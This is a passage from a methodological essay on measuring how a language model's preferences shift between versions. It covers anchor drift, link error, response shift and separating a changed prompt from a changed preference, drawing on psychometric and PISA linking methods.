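The choice of reference also affects which τ values are largest. When Zhang and colleagues replaced English with other reference languages and refitted the model, the lists of the 100 largest τ values shared a little over half their entries on average. Changing the random seed left 90 of the 100 in place. In a series of model versions, the list of worst anchors could similarly depend on which version the analyst uses as the baseline.

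### A few large drifts or many small ones

All these methods work well when a few anchors drift a lot, but poorly when many drift slightly in the same direction. The table gives the error in an unchanged target with ten anchors, constant decisiveness and no sampling noise.

| Drift among the ten anchors | Mean | Median | Exponent of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fall by 3 | +0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Four fall by 0.5 | +0.20 | 0 | 0 |
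| Six fall by 0.5 | +0.30 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Six fall by 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 | +1.05 | +0.75 | 0 |
| All ten fall by 0.3 | +0.30 | +0.30 | +0.30 |

Most studies would do worse than even the second row suggests. With a standard error of 0.28 per raw shift, the measured shifts of four anchors that fell by 0.5 overlap with those of the stable anchors, and the median's error averages about 0.2, the same as the mean's. With roughly 720 answers per anchor in each version, as in Mazeika and colleagues' study, the median's error would average about 0.1. The median handles large drifts well even in small studies because they stand out from the noise.

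Reporting both the mean and the median anchor shift is therefore useful. If they differ by half a logit, a few anchors have probably moved a long way, and the median is the better guess unless those anchors are close to a majority. If they agree, either the anchors have drifted little or many have drifted together, and comparing the mean and median doesn't show which.

None of the simulations above used forced choices from two versions of one model. The formulas for sampling error carry over, but the assumption that clean anchors don't move at all may not. Halpin's method treats sampling error as the only reason clean items differ. Suppose an update moves every anchor slightly and at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2 logits. With 720 answers per anchor in each version, a cutoff of 1.96 standard errors around the true centre would exclude about a third of the anchors. With 7,200, it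 would exclude about three quarters, although no anchor had drifted by an important amount. Adding this ordinary variation to each s_k should help, but nobody seems to have measured how large it is for preferences.

It is also unclear how well a horseshoe prior would work with ten anchors. Zhang and colleagues had 315 prompts in nine languages to learn from about how common large drifts are, whereas two versions and ten anchors give only ten drifts. With so few, the prior would influence the answer much more, so an analyst should at least repeat the fit with a wider prior and a narrower one.

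## Deciding whether the prompt or the preference changed

Suppose the tests flag one anchor, "You receive a hunting rifle", which has fallen by 3 logits since the update. The prompt's meaning may have changed if safety training taught the new version to avoid any text about weapons, so that it no longer compares the rifle with the alternative, such as a kayak. Or the new version may value getting a rifle less than the old one did.

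The anchor has to leave the linking set whether the prompt or the preference changed, because its utility is no longer the same in both versions. If the prompt changed, the 3-logit fall reflects a measurement fault, and the analyst should discard the item. If the preference changed, the fall is a preference shift, possibly the largest in the study, and the analyst should report it and count the rifle as a target. The forced choices can look identical in both cases, so the analyst needs other evidence to tell them apart.

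### Whether a refusal counts as a preference

One could argue that refusing is itself a preference, so the distinction doesn't hold. Training gave the model both its refusals and its preference for kayaks, so it seems arbitrary to call the preference a value and the refusals a fault. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* offers a little evidence for this view, describing a study by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which refusals lined up with models' preferences. But safety training could also explain that result if it lowered an option's utility and made the model refuse it, without either change causing the other.

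The objection is partly right, because a refusal does show a preference about what to say. But the anchor was meant to measure preferences about outcomes. A model might decline to choose between a rifle and a kayak, yet still include a rifle when asked for a hunting trip packing list. A study of how a version responds to sensitive questions should therefore report the refusals as a result, but if the study is about which outcomes the version favours, it has to check whether the fall also appears with other prompts.

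### A second trait in the same item

Psychometricians know this problem from human tests. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) write that when a test works differently in two groups, either the test is flawed or the trait itself differs between them. Their paper, *Position*, argues against giving AI models tests designed for people.

One such flaw is an item that also measures a second trait. A word problem in an arithmetic exam measures reading as well as arithmetic. If two groups are equally good at arithmetic but one reads less well, that group will do worse on the word problem and equally well on the plain sums. The same idea for an option in a forced choice is

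u_i = v_i − κ_i c

where v_i is how much the version values the outcome, c is its caution about text that mentions weapons, and κ_i is how strongly the wording of option i triggers that caution. If κ is 1 for the rifle and 0 for the kayak, and the update raises c by 3, the rifle falls by 3 against every harmless opponent although v_i hasn't changed. The formula also makes a prediction that the analyst can check. Every option that mentions weapons should fall, in proportion to its κ, even if it describes something a person who dislikes rifles would welcome.

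### Response shift

Quality-of-life researchers have a related idea called response shift. According to *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, Howard and colleagues coined the term in 1979 to explain why participants in a programme meant to reduce dogmatism rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, although they described the programme as beneficial in interviews. Howard and colleagues suggested that the participants' standard for what counts as dogmatic had changed. *Response shift in results of patient-reported outcome measures* cites the recurrent finding that people with cancer do not report a lower quality of life than healthy people, perhaps because they have also adapted their standards.

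Most later work on response shift builds on Sprangers and Schwartz's 1999 definition. As *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* explains, the definition covers changes in a person's internal standards (recalibration), in the importance of different parts of life (reprioritization) and in how the person understands the concept being measured (reconceptualization).

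For the rifle, reconceptualization is a change in the prompt's meaning, for example if the new version interprets the question as a request to endorse weapons. Reprioritization is a change in preference, for example if safety now counts for more than recreation. Health researchers have to guard against reprioritization because they want a score to mean the same thing both times, but in a preference study it may be the main finding. Recalibration hardly arises because a forced choice has no rating scale to reinterpret, although a change in decisiveness is similar. Reconceptualization and reprioritization may be hard to separate. *Response shifting*, a review of 14 qualitative health studies, found that they commonly occurred together.

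Howard and colleagues proposed asking people to re-rate their earlier selves after the programme, using their current standards. A new version of a model can't do this because it has no memory of being the old one. But the old version is often still available, so the analyst can ask both versions any new question, which is impossible with people.

### What each explanation predicts

| Check on both versions | If the prompt changed | If the preference changed |
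|---|---|---|
| The same outcome in milder words | Keeps its old utility | Falls about as far as the original |
| Weapon words with a welcome outcome | Falls too | Holds steady or rises |
| A "No preference" option | The new version often takes it | The new version still picks the other option |
| Written reasons | Concern the question, or what an AI should say | Concern the rifle, such as its danger |
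| Behaviour with the outcome at stake | Stays the same | Turns against the rifle |
| Internal activations | Only signals of caution or refusal move | Signals of how much the model values the option move |

No study appears to have run these checks on a drifting preference anchor. Some of the results in the table would be much more informative than others.

### Changing the words

A milder wording might be "You receive the equipment a licensed deer hunter needs". If the original wording falls by 3 logits and the milder one by 0.3, the wording accounts for about 2.7 logits of the fall, which would be strong evidence that the prompt changed. If the milder one falls by 2.8, the evidence for a changed preference is weaker than it looks, because the updated model may infer that the equipment includes a rifle and respond to it in the same way.

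The second row of the table helps distinguish the two explanations. A version that has come to dislike rifles should, if anything, rate "Police destroy 1,000 seized rifles" higher than before, while a version that avoids the subject should rate it lower, along with the hunting rifle. This is probably the most useful of the six checks because the explanations predict changes in opposite directions.

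One paraphrase is not enough, though, because models also respond to trivial changes in a question. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models 180 survey questions and changed only the order of the answers, or whether the model had to reply with a number or the full text. With answers scored from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the average by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the countries in the human data. Testing both model versions with several milder wordings would show how much of a fall comes from such effects.

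### Adding a neutral option

Khan and colleagues also tested one of the best-known findings of Mazeika and colleagues, that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. They asked GPT-4o about every pair of the same eleven countries in both orders, three times each. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, the model ranked some countries above others. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" every time, so every country scored exactly 0.50. Because they averaged ratings instead of refitting the original exchange rates, they tested the general finding but not the specific rates.

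Khan and colleagues conclude that answers like these are largely products of the question format. That seems too strong for this result. A model with no leaning should have spread its forced answers evenly, and averaging over both orders should have removed any bias towards one position. Something systematic probably decided the forced answers, even if it was only a weak tie-breaker. Training may also have taught GPT-4o to claim neutrality about the value of lives, whatever its other choices suggest.

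This makes the model's answer about the rifle more informative when it doesn't choose the neutral option. If the new version passes over "No preference" and picks the kayak, it fairly clearly ranks the rifle lower. If it picks "No preference", it may be indifferent, or it may have learned that neutrality is the safe reply. The second is a real possibility, because the models that Mahajan and colleagues tested often gave neutral answers.

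### Reading the model's reasons

An analyst could also ask both versions to explain their choices. A reply like "I'd rather not compare weapons" suggests that the prompt changed, while "a rifle is dangerous to keep at home" suggests that the preference did. But asking for reasons can alter the choice. In another of Khan and colleagues' experiments, models rated cover letters written to express different cultural values, and requiring the models to give reasons first significantly changed their ratings on three of six cultural dimensions.

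The reasons may also fail to match the answer. Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* compared the two for a small reasoning model fine-tuned on medical advice. When three quarters of the advice was harmful, reasoning and answers nearly always agreed. When all of it was harmful, 22 of 335 replies reasoned acceptably and then gave a bad answer, while 5 reasoned badly and then gave an acceptable one. Kaplan calls this check exploratory and coarse, but it suggests that written reasons can fail to reflect part of a change. The human evidence also calls for some caution, because all 14 studies in *Response shifting* inferred that response shift had occurred. This may mean that response shift is common or that this kind of study is prone to false positives.

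### Putting the outcome at stake

If the new version really values rifles less, its behavior should change as well as its choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested the general idea on seven models. Each wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, and the prompt said a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's fitted utilities, and other models judged the entries blind.

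The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices, but they didn't predict effort. Entries written for a high-utility outcome won 51.2% of decided comparisons (confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). The judges could recognize better work, since entries written under a direct instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons, and the instruction had a clear effect in 25 of 28 model-task combinations.

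If the new version worked equally hard for rifles and kayaks, that would therefore reveal very little, because one would expect the same result if the prompt had changed and apparently also if the preference had. A difference in effort could be ambiguous too. When the sponsor's cause was harmful, the models' entries won only 40.5% of comparisons against entries with no sponsor. The researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the worse work may have come from the same learned caution that the analyst is trying to rule out.

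Other kinds of behaviour may be more useful. Slama and colleagues found that donation advice followed models' preferences, but their results for task performance were mixed or null. However, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models put more weight on a partner's payoff and on the environment in dedicated preference questions than in strategic games. Forced choices may therefore be a poor guide to behaviour even when no anchor has drifted.

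### Looking inside the model

Kaplan's study comes closest to testing whether internal activations can settle the question. Fine-tuning on data that was 75% harmful advice made the model's answers about seeking resources much less safe, but only with reasoning off. The fine-tuning also moved the model's activations in a direction associated with power-seeking, 71% as far as in the model trained only on harmful advice.

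Kaplan took the internal readings with reasoning off, and in that mode the answers had also moved by 71% of their full shift. The disagreement is therefore mainly between two ways of running the same model, rather than between its activations and its answers. If the rifle fell with reasoning off and held its place with reasoning on, the analyst would have to report two results, because neither explanation in the table covers that case.

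The readings also responded to changes that did no harm. Training on correct medical advice alone moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as the subsequent addition of harmful content did, without making the model's behaviour less safe. Changing only the random seed could shift the readings by about 20% of the full shift. Kaplan interpreted the readings by comparing each harmful fine-tune with a matched harmless one. Outside analysts can't do this for a commercial update, and usually can't read the activations. Even with full access, they would need one direction for how much a model values an option and another for how close it is to refusing, and would have to show that the two measure different things.

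### Whether there is a single scale to change

Asking whether the rifle's utility changed assumes that each version has a single, stable utility for it, which may not be true. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models' choices formed very few cycles, and they also tested whether models treated lotteries and exchange rates consistently. *Incoherent Values?* points out that all these tests use a fixed set of outcomes, so they can't show whether the values extend to new ones.

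One test uses seven versions of an outcome, ranked from least to most desirable, and compares each with the same 30 other statements. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. When models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. But when they compared the versions with one of the other statements, how often they chose the version rose or held steady across all seven in only 59.5% of cases.

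The 59.5% pass rate reflects a strict test, because a single dip among the six steps makes a case fail, even a dip of one answer in twenty. If dips occurred independently, that rate would mean that about 92% of the individual steps were in order. The paper also acknowledges that models may be unable to tell some neighbouring grades apart. The results support a utility scale that is roughly right but unreliable in its details. The scale is a reasonable basis for interpreting a fall of 3 logits, but a much weaker one for a fall of 0.3.

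*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* raises a more specific challenge. If a model's choices follow a single noisy ranking of the usual kind, and it chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 70% of the time. A rate of 60% would break this rule without creating a cycle, so models can break it and still show the low cycle rates that Mazeika and colleagues found. In nearly all combinations of seven open models and four tasks, the violations were too large for a single ranking to explain.

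The proposed explanation is that a model switches between several consistent rankings. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, placed Denver third among 50 American cities by population in two of its rankings and 41st in the one it used most. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence against a single ranking. In eight of the 28 combinations, the fitted model needed only one ranking, and according to the paper, correlated noise could look like several rankings.

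### How switching between rankings can look like drift

If models do switch between rankings, an analyst who fits a single scale can find drift where no utility has changed. Leaving out purely random choices, the paper's formula becomes

P(i over j) = Σ_k π_k / (1 + exp(−(u_ik − u_jk)))

where π_k is how often the model uses ranking k. Suppose a kayak, a concert ticket and a desk lamp have utilities of +1, 0 and −1 in both of a model's rankings. The rifle has a utility of +1 in the first ranking and −3 in the second, more cautious one. The old version uses the first ranking 90% of the time and the new version 50% of the time. The table shows how often the rifle wins and what utility an analyst would infer for it from each opponent.

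| Opponent | Old version: rifle wins | Old version: inferred utility | New version: rifle wins | New version: inferred utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kayak (+1) | 45% | +0.81 | 26% | −0.05 |
| Concert ticket (0) | 66% | +0.68 | 39% | −0.45 |
| Desk lamp (−1) | 80% | +0.42 | 50% | −1.00 |

The rifle appears to have fallen by 0.86, 1.13 or 1.42 logits, depending on the opponent, so a test for non-uniform drift could flag it. Yet the prompt means the same thing as before, and the rifle's utility is unchanged in both rankings. The new version only uses the cautious ranking more often. Whether that counts as a change of preference is partly a matter of definition, but it is certainly a finding about the update, and an analyst who dropped the rifle as a faulty anchor would miss it.

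A false alarm can also occur without an update. If an analyst tests the new version twice, mostly against kayaks the first time and mostly against desk lamps the second, the rifle appears to fall by almost a full logit. Using the same opponents for both versions prevents this error.

The obvious remedy is to fit several rankings that both versions share and let only the frequency of each ranking differ between versions, but this takes a lot of data. The paper compared every pair of 50 items under four wordings and in both orders, while ten anchors and a target provide only 55 pairs. A check that needs less data is to estimate the rifle's utility twice within one version, once from comparisons with high-utility items and once from comparisons with low-utility items. If the two estimates differ by more than sampling noise, the single scale was already wrong for the rifle in that version, and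 the analyst should be cautious about attributing the change to the update.

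## Building an anchor set that lasts over many versions

A study that follows a model through five or ten versions needs the same anchors to work at every update. Small linking errors can accumulate, developers retire old versions, and anchors that were stable through one update can fail in the next. Researchers therefore need to report how uncertain the linking is and collect some data before they know whether they will need it.

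### Link error

Link error measures how much a linked comparison depends on which anchors the researchers happened to use. For mean linking, the simplest formula is

link error = SD(anchor shifts) / √(number of anchors)

In the ten-anchor example, two shifts are −3 and eight are 0, so their standard deviation is 1.26 and the link error is 1.26/3.16 = 0.40. The false rise of 0.6 in the target is 1.5 link errors, which is below the usual cutoff of 1.96, so the analyst would not call it significant.

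An analyst who left out the link error would probably mistake the false rise for a real one. With roughly 720 answers per option in each version, as in Mazeika and colleagues' study, the sampling error of the target's shift is about 0.11, so the false rise would be more than five standard errors from zero. Collecting more answers reduces the sampling error but not the link error.

The formula assumes that the anchors are a random sample from a large pool in which the drifts average zero. One-way drift breaks this assumption. If all ten anchors fell by exactly 0.6, the target would show the same false rise, but the standard deviation of the shifts would be zero, and so would the link error. Adding anchors can also make the false rise statistically significant. With twenty anchors, four of which fell by 3, the error in the target is still 0.6 but the link error is only 0.28. A small link error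 means that the anchors moved together, which is reassuring only if there is some other reason to think they didn't move.

### How PISA reports it

PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, publishes link errors for comparisons between years. Its scale originally had a standard deviation of 100 points across OECD countries. According to the OECD's *The construction of reporting scales and of indices*, a link error of zero would mean that the questions' difficulty and discrimination matched perfectly between years.

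Until 2012, PISA calculated link error from shifts in the difficulty of individual questions. Since 2015, it has recalculated each country's earlier average on the new scale and used the spread of the differences from the original averages. In *An examination of the linking error currently used in PISA*, Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2024) conclude that the newer measure doesn't generalize the older one and that the two reflect different kinds of uncertainty. A study of one AI model has no countries to compare, so only the older method applies.

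The link error enters the standard error of a change alongside the two sampling errors. The OECD's *Comparing reading, mathematics and science performance across PISA cycles* (2019) gives the formula as

SE(change) = √(SE_new² + SE_old² + link error²)

Between PISA 2015 and 2018, the link error was 3.93 points for reading and 1.51 for science. Suppose a country's average fell by 8 points in both subjects, with a sampling error of 2.5 points in each year. The standard error of the change would be 5.3 points for reading and 3.8 for science, so only the science fall would be significant. For comparison, the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports that average reading scores fell by about 14 points between 2022 and 2025.

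PISA leaves out link error when it compares groups within one year, such as girls and boys, because moving the scale's origin shifts both groups equally. Mean linking also shifts two targets equally, so link error can be left out of the gap between them too.

### Four updates in a row

Suppose the model goes through four updates, each with a link error of 0.40. If the errors are independent, their squares add, so the link error of the whole chain is 0.40 × √4 = 0.80. But if the anchors drift downwards by an average of 0.6 at each update, the false rise in the target grows to 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. That is 3 times the chain's link error, up from 1.5 times after one update, so a bias too small to be significant in any single comparison becomes significant over all four.

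An analyst can link each version to the one before, or link every version directly to the first. With mean linking and the same anchors throughout, both routes give the same answer because the average shifts add up. The answers differ if the analyst uses a median or removes flagged anchors. Suppose that in each update, two more anchors fall by 3 and stay down. The table shows the error in an unchanged target, ignoring sampling noise.

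| Updates so far | Mean, either route | Median, each version to the one before | Median, each version to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | +1.8 | 0 | +3.0 |
| 4 | +2.4 | 0 | +3.0 |

In each update, eight of the ten anchors don't move, a clear majority. But by the third update, six of the ten have fallen relative to the first version, and the median falls with them. Chaining also introduces error. With the sampling noise assumed earlier, each median is off by about 0.09, which adds up to about 0.36 over four updates.

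Comparing each version with the first catches slow drift better than comparing it with the previous one. An anchor that falls by 0.3 in every update, with a standard error of 0.28, would usually pass each test against the previous version. After four updates it has fallen by 1.2, more than four standard errors. So it makes sense to link each version to the previous one but also test every anchor against the first. Holding the anchors at their original values doesn't remove the link error, because random DIF still adds variability to the estimates, as Robitzsch (2025) discusses in *Linking error estimation in fixed item parameter calibration*.

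Link errors don't always grow with the length of the chain. PISA's reading link error was 3.93 between 2015 and 2018, but 3.52 between 2009 and 2018. If each of the three links from 2009 to 2018 had added an independent error of 3.93, the total would have been 6.8. For trends over several rounds, the OECD simulates 2,000 sets of correlated link errors.

PISA also combines the two routes. For the 2022 test, it reused 74 of 234 mathematics questions. It first fixed the old questions at their 2018 values, which came from a joint analysis of several earlier rounds, and then re-estimated the values of some that no longer fitted. An analyst of model versions could similarly fit all the versions together, giving each anchor the same utility in every version except where the data clearly show a change.

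### When the old version is gone

Once a developer retires a version, the analyst has only its saved answers. They can still refit utilities, change the refusal rule and compare any pair the old version answered, but they cannot ask it new questions. If the hunting rifle's utility falls three versions later, the analyst cannot ask the first version about "the equipment a licensed deer hunter needs", and so loses the most useful checks for separating a changed prompt from a changed preference.

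New anchors also can't be linked directly to a retired version that was never tested on them. If version 3 is still available, it can answer pairs that mix old and new anchors, which puts both sets on one scale. Version 4 can then be linked to version 3 through the new anchors, and version 3 to version 1 through the old ones. The extra link adds its own error. It is easier to run spare anchors and alternative wordings on every version from the start, even if most are never needed.

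*Version Drift*, a newsletter article about AI evaluation, recommends recording the exact model identifier and whether it is pinned to one release or can move to another. It also suggests keeping a frozen anchor set alongside a changing set of new tests. For preferences, the changing set would hold the targets. Researchers can add targets at any time, as long as they test both versions being compared on the new ones.

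### The 1986 reading scores

The best-known warning about changing a test comes from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tracks what American pupils know. Average reading scores for 9- and 17-year-olds fell so steeply between 1984 and 1986 that few people found the results plausible. Many of the questions were the same in both years, but in 1986 they appeared in a different order and alongside different material.

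Albert Beaton and Rebecca Zwick led the investigation. In 1988, NAEP gave the 1984 and 1986 versions of the test to comparable groups of pupils and found that the changes in the test had contributed to the fall. Beaton and Zwick concluded that anyone who wants to measure change should keep the measure the same.

For forced choices, this means keeping the same wording, option order, opponents, temperature, system prompt and scoring script. An analyst who tidies the prompt between versions can't separate the effect of the tidying from the effect of the update.

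However, fixed prompts can't guarantee a fixed measure when the model changes. In 1986 the booklet changed, but the pupils read it in much the same way as before. After a model update, the prompt is the same, but the new version may write a page of reasoning before giving the answer letter that the old version gave immediately. Changing the prompt to stop this reasoning might make the two versions more comparable, although it would break the rule of keeping prompts fixed.

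When the prompt has to change, the analyst can repeat the NAEP experiment with little extra work by giving the old version both prompts. Suppose the old version puts the target at +0.5 with the old prompt and +0.9 with the new one. If the new version also puts it at +0.9 with the new prompt, the model update probably had no effect. Giving the new version the old prompt as well would show whether the prompts differ by the same 0.4 in that version.

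PISA faced a similar problem in 2015, when it moved to computers and began ignoring questions left blank at the end of the test instead of counting them as wrong. This is much like switching from counting refusals as wrong answers to an anchor item to dropping them. PISA didn't recalculate its past results, and accounted for the uncertainty in the link error. A researcher who has saved every raw reply can rescore the old version's answers under the new rule.

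### Choosing the anchors

The number of anchors needed depends on how much link error is acceptable. If anchor drifts have a standard deviation of 1 logit, roughly the figure from the ability tests, a link error of 0.2 requires 25 independent anchors. Anchors on the same topic are not independent, though. If 30 anchors cover five topics and half of the variance in drift is shared within a topic, the true link error is √(0.5/5 + 0.5/30) = 0.34, slightly worse than with ten anchors on ten unrelated topics. The simple formula, which assumes independence, gives about 0.18. Adding topics therefore helps more than adding anchors to topics already covered.

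A single anchor is the riskiest choice because there are no other anchors to show whether it has drifted. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) compared how people and nine AI models used a ten-question hate speech scale. They aligned the human and AI scales using only the question about a comment's sentiment. Questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide were then much further from the milder questions on the AI scale than on the human one. If the sentiment question were a bad anchor, those gaps would stay the same, but every question's position on the AI scale would be wrong relative to the human scale.

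Some anchors should have higher utility than the targets and some lower, but none should be so extreme that it always wins or always loses. This rules out a set of only household objects if the targets are outcomes like "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Better anchors might range from "You receive a desk lamp" to "A small town reopens its library" and "A regional hospital repairs its roof".

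Anchors should also avoid subjects that safety training is likely to touch, such as weapons, medicine, politics and the treatment of groups of people. Named companies and current events are risky too, because new knowledge can change how much a model values them. This differs from normal testing practice. The OECD, for example, requires the questions shared between years to cover the different parts of the subject, since a reading test linked only through easy stories might miss a change in how pupils read arguments. With preferences, covering the sensitive subjects would put the items most likely to drift into the anchor set. Leaving them out means that any reported shift is relative to everyday items such as lamps and libraries, and researchers should describe it that way.

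Each anchor needs several wordings. With three, if one starts to trigger refusals and falls by 3 logits, the anchor's average falls by only 1, and comparing the wordings shows which one to examine. The saved data should include the full text of refusals and unreadable replies, because a count alone can't be rescored.

The rules for excluding anchors matter as much as the anchors. In the ten-anchor example, the unchanged target appears to rise by anywhere from 0, without the two fallen anchors, to 3, with only those two. An analyst who sees such results before choosing the rules could justify almost any of them, so analysts should set the rules before running the new version. A reasonable rule might exclude any anchor whose refusal rate rises by more than 5 percentage points or whose shift is more than 1 logit from the median. The rules should also set a minimum number of remaining anchors,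 since a set reduced from ten to three probably can't support an absolute claim about any target.

Even with fixed rules, the report should give the result both with and without the doubtful anchors. Readers learn much more from seeing that a shift of 0.6 vanishes when two anchors are removed than from seeing a single estimate with a wide interval.

### Anchors with a known answer

Some AI evaluations have anchors whose true values come from outside the model. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) considers a company that uses one AI model to judge another's replies. If the scores drop, either the product has become worse or the judge has become stricter. Li's solution is to keep a fixed set of replies that people have already rated and have the current judge rescore them regularly. Product changes can't affect these replies or their human ratings, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human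 ratings changes, the judge must have changed.

Li tested this by replacing the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher scores. On five aspects of chatbot replies, the average score rose by at most 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Detection depended heavily on the number of anchors and how often the judge scored them. With 50 anchors and one check per 20 replies, the method detected the switch in 4 of 60 simulated runs. With 200 anchors and one check per five replies, it detected the switch in all 60. On a second dataset, of text summaries, it detected the switch in 4 of 60 runs with the first setting and 50 of 60 with the second.

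The experiment also shows that monitoring anchors continuously can cause frequent false alarms. When Li repeated an ordinary significance test after every new anchor score, the test raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs on chatbot replies in which nothing had changed. A test designed for repeated checks did so in about 3%. Someone who checks preference anchors every day, in case the developer has changed the model without announcing it, would need the second kind of test.

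Preference anchors have no equivalent of the human ratings. People can judge how helpful a reply is, but a kayak has no correct utility to check a new version against. The old version's utility only records what that version chose. The nearest substitute is a pair with an obviously better option, such as receiving $20 or $10. If a new version starts choosing the $10, something has probably gone wrong with the prompt or the scoring. Such pairs can test the procedure, but they can't set the scale, because they fix only the order of the two options and not the distance between them.

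Even human ratings can go out of date. Li notes that if people's idea of a good reply changes, a gap between the judge's ratings and the old human ones is no longer clearly due to the judge, and the anchors need fresh ratings.

### Linking through shared models

Test developers can also link two tests through people who took both. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this with AI models in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*. They had results from more than 3,000 models on five large benchmarks. There were too many questions to analyse together, so they divided them into groups of at least 100 and fitted each group separately. Every model had answered every question, and they assumed that a model's ability was the same whichever group it was measured on. They could therefore use the differences between its ability estimates to align the groups' scales.

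It is tempting to try the same with preferences by adding a third model that answers all the pairs. Unfortunately, this doesn't solve the problem of comparing one old version with one new one. Shared models link two sets of questions, whereas here the questions are already the same and the respondents differ. If model m's true utility for option i is u_im, its fit gives

fitted utility = u_im + c_m

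where c_m is that model's own arbitrary constant. The old and new versions have two unknown constants. A third model brings a third, and its choices contain no information about the other two. Adding 3,000 models would add 3,000 constants.

Other models can still help researchers choose anchors and check the testing procedure. Options are better candidates for anchors if their relative positions are similar across many models and have stayed similar through past updates. A researcher can also keep an open model on their own computer and run it alongside every new version as a control. Its weights never change, so if its choices shift by more than sampling noise, the cause must be the prompts, the software or the settings. If they don't shift, the researcher can rule out most faults in the testing procedure, but still can't tell which of the new version's anchors moved.
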